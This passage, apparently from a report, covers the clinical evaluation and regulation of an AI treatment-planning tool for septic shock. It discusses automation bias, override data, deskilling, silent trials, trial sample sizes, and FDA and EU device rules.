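If doctors decide before seeing the AI's advice, reviewers can see what the advice changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. For sepsis, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes an independent first assessment, along with practice sessions that include deliberately wrong advice. A hospital could also use those sessions to estimate its own doctors' c and f. However, doctors who decide first may defend their initial choice, and deciding first takes time that a patient in shock may not have.

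Side-by-side rollouts would show the doctor the tool's comparison. If the ranges for fluid and norepinephrine overlap almost completely, the doctor can see that the tool offers little help in choosing between them. But smooth curves can look convincing even when they are wrong, and doctors may dislike an accurate display of uncertainty. One participant who saw several options in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) suggests supporting the steps of a doctor's reasoning instead of giving a recommendation to accept or reject. The doctor could use a rollout this way to answer a narrow question, such as how another litre of fluid would affect the man's oxygen level.

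A display of similar real patients can reproduce confounding by indication and make a helpful drug look harmful unless it matches patients on severity, even though their outcomes, unlike simulated ones, really happened. There may also be too few similar patients for each treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues' model divided 100 similar cases among 12 treatments, an average of about eight each, and one death among eight patients changes the death rate by more than 12 percentage points. In the eye-tracking study, doctors rated the explanation based on training examples 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general.

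Requiring a reason for every override would produce useful records, but it might increase automation bias by making it quicker to accept the advice than to reject it. Asking for a reason in a random sample of acceptances would reduce that imbalance. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides to improve the system until doctors have less cause to disagree. This is risky unless someone checks the overrides first. In the earlier example, 135 of the 195 overrides (69%) rejected a correct recommendation, so a tool trained on them could get worse while its override rate fell.

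The value of a second doctor depends on which cases that doctor reviews. Suppose the second doctor judges independently and, like the first, overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. If this doctor reviews everything the first one accepted, they catch 24 more wrong recommendations but override 115 more right ones, and the worst-case total rises from 175 errors to 266. If they instead review only the first doctor's 195 overrides, and an override stands only when both agree, the total falls from 175 to 84. In practice, two doctors looking at the same screen will often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller.

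Abstention helps most when the tool withholds the recommendations that doctors are least able to check. The tool should say why it is abstaining, such as "no recent lactate" or "too few similar patients received fluid first", and name a senior doctor to call. It should not leave a greyed-out recommendation on the screen, because a busy doctor may follow it anyway. The hospital also needs someone to answer these calls at night, especially since the junior doctors in the simulated ward asked for help so often.

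### Time pressure and alerts

Doctors in the experiments had more time than they would have on many wards. Scenarios in the eye-tracking study took an average of 5.4 minutes. A planner that made a recommendation every four hours for each patient in a 20-bed unit would produce 120 a day, and reviewing them at that pace would take nearly 11 hours. Even at 106 seconds each, the median time per case in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, reviewing them would take three and a half hours. This workload is a good reason to use the septic shock tool only when a patient first meets the entry criteria.

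Doctors would also see obvious errors far less often than in the experiments. Roughly one in 450 of SepsisAgent's decisions broke its developers' rules on extreme doses. A doctor who has accepted hundreds of sensible recommendations is unlikely to study the next one as carefully as someone in a simulation where one in three is dangerous. Automatic rules should catch these rare extremes, because software applies the same check to every decision.

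Too many warnings can also disrupt doctors' work. Some doctors in a Norwegian study of AI in colonoscopy, discussed below, found the AI's sound signal especially disturbing. For the septic shock tool, developers should report how many times it interrupts doctors per shift and how many of those interruptions lead to a useful change in treatment.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs the skill to judge the case without the tool, and routine use of AI might weaken that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients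 in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The centres used the date to decide which examinations were done with AI, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let the original skill lapse. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

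A later prospective study found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

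Both studies provide little evidence about septic shock, where doctors choose treatments instead of searching an image. To monitor the risk, hospitals could have doctors treat some simulated patients without the tool every few months and compare their decisions with those from before the tool was introduced.

### Responsibility and what to tell patients

The case for clinician review is that doctors know things the model does not and can act on them. Without a doctor, no one could ask the man's family what he would want. Doctors also stopped most of the dangerous doses in the simulated ward, spotted most of AMIE's fabrications, and improved on poor advice in complex sepsis cases.

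The case against relying on clinician review is that the doctor may take the blame for errors that nobody at the bedside could have found. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. A doctor with two minutes and a confounded survival estimate lacks at least the knowledge and mental space. Fear of blame can also distort decisions. *SimClinician* (2025) notes that, without clear norms, professionals worried about their reputation may resist correct advice.

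Each argument seems right about a different kind of error. Review is an essential safeguard against wrong inputs, contraindications and plans the patient would not want, but it cannot make up for weak evidence about treatment effects. Legal duties of oversight aside, a fair division of responsibility would make developers and the hospital answerable for the simulated effects, the alert load and the time allowed for review, and the doctor answerable for checking the patient, the inputs and the suitability of the treatment.

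Patients should hear about the tool in terms that match this division. For the man in septic shock, who may be too ill to discuss it, the doctor might tell his family:

> A computer program compared two treatments using the records of earlier patients and suggested norepinephrine. I checked that the information about him was correct and that the drug is suitable for him. I can't check the program's prediction, and we don't yet know whether using the program helps patients survive.

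In an emergency, this conversation may have to wait until after treatment has started. Telling families only that "a doctor checked the recommendation" would mislead most of them, because they would think the doctor had confirmed the predicted benefit.

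## Testing the tool prospectively with patients

To find out whether the septic shock tool helps patients survive, researchers have to study new patients whose doctors use it. They would normally work up to that in three stages.

| | Silent running | Early supervised use | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The tool runs on live records, but the treating doctors don't see its output | A few trained doctors see the advice, and a senior doctor checks each case | Chance decides which patients' doctors see the advice |
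| Main measurements | Missing or late inputs, calibration, abstentions, unsafe advice | Overrides, time taken, misunderstandings, harm | Deaths, days out of hospital, complications |
| Reasons to stop | Faulty inputs, or forecast errors above an agreed limit | Unsafe advice that reaches a patient, or a display that doctors misread | Clear harm or clear benefit at a planned interim check |
| What it cannot show | Whether the advice would have helped | Whether patients do better than under usual care | Whether the result holds at other hospitals or for later versions |
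| What success permits | Showing the advice to a few doctors | A randomised trial | An application for wider use |

### Silent running

Silent running tests things that a stored database cannot, such as whether the latest lactate reaches the software before the doctor has to decide. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed at this stage. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

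The new patients were younger, but adding age and the affected side to the model's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format, since the training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team had used these patients to find the fault, so that figure was not an independent result. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91. The developers of the septic shock tool should likewise restart the silent period after any repair.

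The silent period also has to include enough patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which the researchers stored predicted lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions and compared them with the actual ones. Septic shock is less common, and a hospital with 30 eligible patients a month would have 180 after six months. Its observed death rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so several hospitals would need to take part.

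The developers must also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output exposes a danger, such as a norepinephrine rate charted at ten times the real dose. Someone outside the clinical team could report the charting error without revealing the tool's recommendation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking the tool in patient subgroups and stress-testing it with abnormal inputs before the next stage.

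### Why silent running cannot show benefit

Suppose the tool runs silently, with its recommendations hidden from doctors, and recommends norepinephrine first for 600 patients. The doctors give norepinephrine to 420 of them and more fluid to the other 180. Researchers can check the tool's norepinephrine forecasts against what happened to the 420 and its fluid forecasts against what happened to the 180. But they can't see how the 180, whose treatment the tool would have changed, would have fared with norepinephrine.

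Comparing the two groups does not solve the problem, because confounding by indication affects new records as much as old ones. Suppose 105 of the 420 patients die (25%) and 58 of the 180 die (32%), so that the hidden advice seems to have been right. If the families of 40 of the 180 had asked doctors not to escalate care, and 23 of those 40 died, then 35 of the other 140 died, which is the same 25% rate as among the 420.

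### Early use with a few patients

In the next stage, a few trained doctors might use the tool for 30 patients, with a senior doctor checking each case before anyone acts on the advice. This tests whether doctors can use the tool safely. Researchers record how long the advice takes to read, why doctors override it, whether they understand an abstention, and every unsafe recommendation, including those that nobody followed.

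Death counts are almost no use for judging the tool's safety at this stage. If 30% of patients die under usual care, we would expect about nine deaths among the 30 patients. If the tool raised mortality to 40%, we would expect about 12, and a study this small couldn't reliably distinguish that increase from chance. The stopping rules should therefore depend on events that researchers can trace to the tool. They might pause the study if the tool recommends a dose outside its limits, if a doctor acts on another patient's forecast, or if reading the advice delays treatment by more than ten minutes. Even if none of these events occurs in 30 patients, their true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

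DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is the reporting guideline for early studies of this kind. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, its developers consulted 151 experts, and the guideline covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe the intended patients and users, current practice, where the tool fits into care, and its intended effect on patients.

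### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 30% of eligible patients die within 28 days under usual care, and the developers hope that the tool will lower this to 27%. If researchers randomise individual patients, the number they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these death rates,

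n = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.1971) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,550,

so the trial needs about 7,100 patients. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 9,500. A trial of 1,000 patients, the size of ARISE FLUIDS, could reliably detect only a fall of about eight points.

Even a three-point fall is optimistic. Neither strategy in ARISE FLUIDS did better on the main outcome, so a tool that chooses between them can probably help only by matching treatments to patients. Suppose that starting norepinephrine first lowers mortality by six points in half of patients and raises it by six in the other half, and that doctors currently choose correctly half the time. A perfect tool would lower mortality from 30% to 27%. A tool that chose correctly 75% of the time would lower it only to 28.5%, and a trial would need about 29,000 patients to detect that difference.

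### Randomising patients, doctors or wards

ARISE FLUIDS randomised individual patients through a central web-based system that balanced the groups within each hospital. Howe and colleagues explain that staff could not be blinded to the treatment, so the trial needed an objective main outcome. A trial of the septic shock tool could use the same design, randomising whether each patient's doctor sees the tool's advice.

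The drawback is contamination, because doctors who see the advice for some patients may start treating their other patients the same way. If this lowered mortality in the usual-care group from 30% to 29%, the difference between the groups would shrink from three percentage points to two. The trial would then need about 15,800 patients and would underestimate the tool's benefit.

Randomising doctors would reduce contamination in a clinic where each patient sees one doctor. In intensive care, a patient may have three or four doctors in two days, so researchers would more likely randomise whole wards. But patients on the same ward share staff and habits, which makes their outcomes more alike, so each additional patient provides less information. The number of patients has to increase by a factor of

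1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. The table assumes 100 patients per ward.

| Intracluster correlation ρ | Multiplier | Patients needed | Wards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7,100 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 14,100 | 141 |
| 0.02 | 2.98 | 21,200 | 212 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 42,200 | 422 |

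Enrolling more patients per ward helps less and less. With ρ at 0.02, the trial needs at least 142 wards, however many patients each one enrols. Randomising individual patients rather than wards can therefore be cheaper, even with a fair amount of contamination. In ward trials, staff also know which group the next patient will join, so software should apply the entry criteria automatically to stop anyone steering sicker patients into or out of the trial.

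A more efficient design would randomise only when the doctor and the tool disagree. The doctor records a plan, and the software compares it with the tool's hidden recommendation. If they differ, the software randomly decides whether to show the doctor the recommendation. In the example with the perfect tool, the doctor and the tool disagree on half of the patients, whose mortality would fall from 33% to 27%. If doctors always followed the advice they saw, the trial would need to screen about 3,600 patients and randomise about 1,800 to detect that fall. If they followed it half the time, the fall would be three percentage points and the trial would need to randomise about 7,500. Having doctors decide before seeing the recommendation also takes time.

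### What to measure and which version to test

The trial's main outcome should matter to patients. For septic shock, that could be survival to 28 days or days alive and out of hospital, with kidney failure and fluid in the lungs as safety outcomes. A trial using blood pressure as its main outcome would need far fewer patients, but blood pressure is a poor guide to survival.

The tool should also run silently for the usual-care group, so that researchers know which of those patients it would have abstained for. They can then compare the patients it advised on with the usual-care patients it would have advised on. Comparing them with the whole usual-care group would be unfair, because the tool may abstain for the sickest patients. The main analysis should still analyse everyone in the group they were randomised to, including patients for whom the tool gave no advice.

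Fan and colleagues list override and abstention rates among the measures for systems that plan treatment. Doctors could also count unsafe recommendations in a random sample, without knowing whether each came from the tool or a colleague. Reviewing only recommendations that caused harm would miss dangerous ones that someone overrode. An independent committee should check deaths at planned points. It might stop the trial early for benefit only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 trials, but act on weaker evidence of harm.

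The trial also needs a model that stays the same throughout. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026), a framework for using patient simulations in drug trials, requires developers to train, validate and lock a model before applying it to a trial. But recruiting 7,100 patients would take about three years if 50 hospitals each enrolled four a month, and the developers would almost certainly want to release a better model in that time. A software fix is acceptable if it leaves every recommendation unchanged on a fixed set of test cases. Any other change creates a new version, whose results researchers should report separately. If a new version were introduced halfway through, each version would have about 3,550 patients, enough to detect only a fall of about four points.

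*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* summarises two reporting guidelines from 2020 for trials of AI systems. SPIRIT-AI applies to the trial protocol, which must describe the planned system, the workflow, and how staff will handle inputs and outputs. CONSORT-AI applies to the published results, which must report how people interacted with the system, what skills they needed and what errors occurred. Following both guidelines makes a trial easier to judge, but the trial can still be too small or measure the wrong outcome.

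### The nearest completed trials

Patient world models have come closest to a proper treatment trial in diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part of the system, which the developers call a patient model, is effectively a patient world model. It turns a patient's history into a hidden state, then predicts how that state and the patient's glucose will change over the next day under given insulin doses. Another part learns to choose doses by trying them on this simulated patient and by imitating doctors.

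Researchers tested the tool in three stages. First, an expert panel preferred its plans to the treating doctors' plans in about 64% of comparisons on past cases. Endocrinologists then judged its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. Finally, the tool guided dosing for 16 patients over five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

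The last study had no control group, so it can't show that the system caused the fall in glucose. The patients had come into a specialist ward to get their glucose under control, so it would probably have fallen anyway. The study also had only 16 patients, so the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could be as high as 17%.

In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a related system, iNCDSS. It uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict the insulin dose directly from the record, so it has no transition model and cannot produce a rollout. Daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L over a week in 23 patients, but there was no control group to show whether it would have fallen as much without the system.

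Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, then randomised 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses recommended by iNCDSS or chosen by senior endocrinologists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Specialists did almost as well without the system, which suggests that much of the fall in the earlier study would have happened without it.

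The trial was designed to show that the system was non-inferior to the specialists, meaning no more than six points worse. It succeeded, because the lower end of the interval was −2.7. But glucose control varied more between patients than the researchers had assumed. If the system had been exactly as good as the specialists, a trial this precise would have had only about a 60% chance of showing non-inferiority, compared with the planned 80%.

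A tool that matches senior specialists would be valuable on wards that have none, but the trial didn't include such wards. Doctors adopted 752 of the tool's 760 recommendations, so the trial also provides little evidence on whether they would catch a bad one. Five days of glucose readings are also weak evidence about survival or the complications of diabetes.

Systems built on other kinds of model have been used with patients, including the digital twins in the two diabetes trials mentioned earlier. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2019 randomised trial of d-Nav, an app that adjusts insulin every one to four weeks from glucose readings and patterns. Patients whose clinicians had its help controlled their glucose better than those whose clinicians worked alone. Fan and colleagues describe a world model for ultrasound that guided operators to the right view of the neck artery in 83% of attempts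 on volunteers, but its actions are probe movements, not treatments.

There is much less evidence from intensive care. A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, found only six eligible studies among 5,987 citations. In sepsis, SepsisAgent has been tested only by off-policy evaluation. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports that its policy, which learns doses from past records, had a higher estimated reward than clinicians and compared well with them on dosing. These results don't show what happens to patients treated on the policy's advice.

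No learned patient world model appears to have entered a randomised treatment trial by early December 2026. *Medical World Model* states that no treatment planner had been validated prospectively. RL-DITR, which was tested in an uncontrolled study of 16 patients, is a small exception if such a study counts as validation.

### When a large trial is disproportionate

*AI as an intervention* points out that randomised trials of AI are expensive, and not every tool needs one with 7,100 patients. Silent running is enough for a tool that only forecasts how many beds a unit will need. The effect of an insulin dose shows within hours and doctors can correct the dose the next day, so a trial of 149 patients was informative. In a rare disease with 200 eligible patients a year, a trial as large as the septic shock trial would take 35 years to recruit.

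A large randomised trial of the septic shock tool seems justified before hospitals use it routinely, though some cheaper studies should come first. The case against a large trial is that doctors already use both treatments, so the tool's advice would rarely be outlandish. But the wrong choice might lead to deaths, and no one can tell from the records or at the bedside which treatment is better for a given patient.

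One way to test the tool is to reuse a finished trial, as in the earlier tests of predicted benefit. The developers could run the frozen tool on the ARISE FLUIDS participants' records from before randomisation. Suppose it recommends vasopressors first for 400 participants and fluid first for 600. About half of each group will have been randomly assigned the recommended treatment, so the developers can fairly compare their outcomes with those of the other half. The comparison could detect only large effects, and it wouldn't test whether doctors follow the advice, but it needs no new patients and avoids confounding by indication.

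If a model's advice amounts to a simple rule, researchers can test the rule without the software. In November, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported on a randomised trial in which starting vasopressin earlier in septic shock did not lower mortality or improve other outcomes. The report does not link the trial to any AI system, but developers whose planner recommends earlier vasopressin would now need good evidence that it can identify patients who benefit. They could also check whether a model frozen before November predicts the trial's result.

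Once a hospital uses the tool, it can keep randomising by hiding the advice for some patients. If it hides the advice for 10% of patients instead of 50%, detecting a fall from 30% to 27% would take about 19,700 patients instead of 7,100. A network of hospitals could include that many during ordinary care.

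## Authorisation, software updates and monitoring after release

A developer needs more than good trial results to sell the septic shock tool. In the United States and the European Union, software that helps doctors choose an urgent treatment generally counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment before it can be sold. In the United States, a trial of a device that could seriously harm patients also needs the regulator's approval before it begins.

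### When the tool is a device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not oversee all software that advises doctors, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. The FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The table applies the criteria to the septic shock tool.

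| To be exempt, the software must | The septic shock tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse a medical image, a signal from a test device, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system | Reads 24 hours of hourly heart rates and blood pressures | Probably fails |
| Display or analyse medical information | A single lactate result qualifies, but an hourly series probably does not | Probably fails |
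| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Shows a doctor the risk of death under two treatments | Depends on the display |
| Let the professional review the basis of the advice independently, so as not to rely mainly on it | Advises on a decision that doctors make within the hour | Fails |

The tool would have to pass all four, so it is a device.

Under the first criterion, the FDA counts repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, but not an occasional blood pressure reading taken at a clinic. Its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from a patient's record to warn of deterioration. Developers of a patient world model could avoid meeting this definition of a pattern by using only the latest values, but they would lose the patient's history, which is much of the reason for building such a model. CLARITY and MeWM more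 clearly fail the criterion because they analyse scans.

The third criterion allows a prioritised list of options but not a specific treatment instruction. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when software recommends a single option because it is the only clinically appropriate one. That policy would not help here, since doctors reasonably use both fluid and norepinephrine. A screen showing the risk under each treatment is therefore more likely to meet the criterion than one with an instruction to start norepinephrine.

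To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling doctors who the software is for, which inputs it uses, how the developers built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's data. The septic shock developers could supply all of this, but the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the advice. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse.

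Even with more time, a doctor could not tell whether the predicted difference in mortality came from confounding. A slower tool, such as one that compares diabetes drugs using a few laboratory results, might therefore qualify for the exemption even though doctors could not verify its predicted treatment effects. The FDA's examples suggest that qualifying would be difficult. In one example, software that ranks depression treatments using published studies counts as a device because it does not give doctors the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

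The four criteria are law, but the guidance is not binding, and the Act does not mention urgency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 version thought some of its conditions had no basis in the statute. A developer could make the same argument about the rule on urgent decisions, but relying on it to release a tool for septic shock would be risky.

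The amount of evidence the FDA would want depends partly on the device's class. A class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, while a class III device needs full premarket approval. If a moderate-risk device has no equivalent, the FDA can create a new class II category with its own conditions, called special controls. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports a final order confirming such a category for software that predicts how tissue responds after ablation, a procedure that destroys diseased tissue. Another class II category covers software that predicts whether a patient's circulation will respond to fluid. Neither involves a claim that patients are more likely to survive with one treatment than another, so the septic shock tool might not fit an existing category.

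The rules may also change for tools built on language models, such as SepsisAgent. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The septic shock tool would score low on independence and high on seriousness. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

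### Device class and human oversight in Europe

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Its Rule 11, quoted in OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24*, puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa unless those decisions could do serious harm. If they could cause death or irreversible deterioration, the software belongs in class III.

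That is the natural class for the septic shock tool. Its developers might argue for class IIb on the basis of guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member state representatives. The guidance discusses an international framework that separates software that treats or diagnoses from software that only guides care. In either class, a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, must examine the tool before its release.

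The Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11 in December 2025. Software would be in class I unless an exception put it in a higher class, according to RAPS's *Don't change course based on proposed MDR, IVDR reforms*. COCIR, an industry association, objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that terms such as "inform" and "drive" remain too open to interpretation. The proposal was still at its first reading in November 2026, according to BILL's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*.

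The AI Act applies alongside the device law. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body also count as high-risk AI systems, though this does not change their device class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year.

| Date | What happens for AI medical devices |
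|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements start to apply, including human oversight |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were already in use |

A tool released before August 2028 does not have to meet these requirements until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. This could discourage developers from improving old models. It is unclear whether retraining a model without altering its structure would count as a significant change.

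The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override its advice and stop the system.

Doctors can easily override the septic shock tool because it gives no drugs itself, but its limits are harder for them to understand because they can't check its survival comparison. Making doctors aware of automation bias may not help much, since the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the AI's suggestions contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on developers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

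Article 14 might never apply directly to medical devices. The December 2025 proposal would also move them to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Legislators rejected a similar move during negotiations over the July amendment, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, but the device proposal is still pending.

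### How much evidence authorised devices had

Authorisation does not mean that a device has improved patients' health. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021) examined the public FDA summaries for 130 AI devices. The summaries for 126 described only retrospective studies, and none of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective one. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices (43%) and randomised trials for only 22.

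The pattern has continued as the number of devices has grown. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found clinical performance studies in the summaries of 505 of 903 devices, and only 12 of those studies were randomised.

These figures may understate the evidence, because public summaries can omit studies that the FDA saw. Most of the devices analyse medical images, and stored scans with known diagnoses are a reasonable test of whether software can find a tumour. Stored records cannot show in the same way whether norepinephrine would have saved a patient, so a hospital considering an authorised treatment planner should ask for the trial report and ask which version of the model the trial tested and how many patients it included.

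### Earning credibility for one use

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs. The FDA built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes those that rely on machine learning. A patient world model therefore can't gain acceptance by following the FDA's document, but its reasoning is still useful.

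The assessment starts with the context of use, which defines what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the decision. The developers then judge the model risk by how much the simulation influences the decision and how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong. A model that helps a manager estimate next week's demand for beds has low risk, because the manager has other figures and can correct a mistake. The same model has high risk when it compares treatments for a patient in septic shock, because the doctor has no other estimate of the patient's survival under each treatment and a mistake could kill the patient.

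Higher risk calls for stronger evidence of three kinds. Verification checks that the software calculates what its developers intended. Suppose it estimates mortality by simulating 256 futures under each treatment, the number that Akagi and colleagues used for each patient. If the model's true answers are 25% and 30%, chance alone gives the estimated difference a margin of error of

1.96 × √[(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 256] = 7.7 percentage points.

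The tool could easily favour a different treatment each time the doctor ran it. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,300 futures per treatment, unless the developers used a more efficient sampling method.

Validation compares the simulation with reality, and the comparison has to match the context of use. A simulated comparison of survival between treatments can be validated against the results of a randomised trial, at least for patients like those in the trial. Accurate forecasts of blood pressure under usual care can't validate it.

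The third kind of evidence, uncertainty quantification, shows how much the answer could change because of limited data, uncertain inputs or doubtful assumptions, including hidden confounding. Fan and colleagues note that a US National Academies report named all three kinds of evidence as basic research needs for digital twins used in decisions.

### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

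The best-known example of such acceptance is a type 1 diabetes simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. In January 2008, the FDA accepted it in place of animal trials for testing insulin control algorithms, which calculate how much insulin a pump should give. Researchers test an algorithm on 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and check how often their glucose goes too high or too low.

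Accepting simulations in place of animal trials was valuable because simulations take hours, while animal trials take months. But the acceptance covered only whether an algorithm was safe enough to try in people. Human trials still had to follow, and in those trials researchers could watch participants' glucose and step in if it fell. The first version of the simulator also did not represent the body's defences against low glucose well, and the developers had to improve this in a later version.

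The diabetes simulator's credibility does not extend to the septic shock tool. The simulator uses equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, which its developers based on experiments that measured those movements directly in volunteers who ate meals containing chemical tracers. A model trained on hospital records must instead infer the effect of norepinephrine from doctors' treatment choices.

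The two simulators also have different uses. A mistake in the diabetes simulator could let a poor algorithm into a closely supervised trial, whereas a mistake in the septic shock tool could immediately change a patient's treatment. A patient world model might start in a narrow role like the diabetes simulator's, such as helping researchers reject obviously dangerous dosing rules before a trial, provided that it had reproduced the harms of such rules in earlier trials.

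### Planning updates in advance

A developer will want to update the tool as drugs, laboratory equipment and patients change. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Under a 2022 law, the developer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

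The plan has three parts: the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must be specific, because the plan can't serve as general permission to improve the model. For example, a plan could specify retraining once a year on new patients from the same hospitals, with the same inputs and intended use, and list the tests that each version must pass, but "We will retrain as needed" is too vague.

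The table suggests what different changes to the septic shock tool should trigger.

| Change | What to do before release |
|---|---|
| New layout or wording | Test whether doctors still understand the advice and catch planted errors |
| New laboratory analyser or record system | Check the inputs and repeat silent running |
| Recalibration to local patients | Recheck each predicted risk and the difference between treatments |
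| Retraining on newer records | Repeat the tests of accuracy, treatment effects, subgroups and abstention |
| New encoder or underlying language model | Repeat every test, and probably seek a new authorisation |
| New treatment, new kind of patient or automatic dosing | Treat it as a new intended use and seek a new authorisation |

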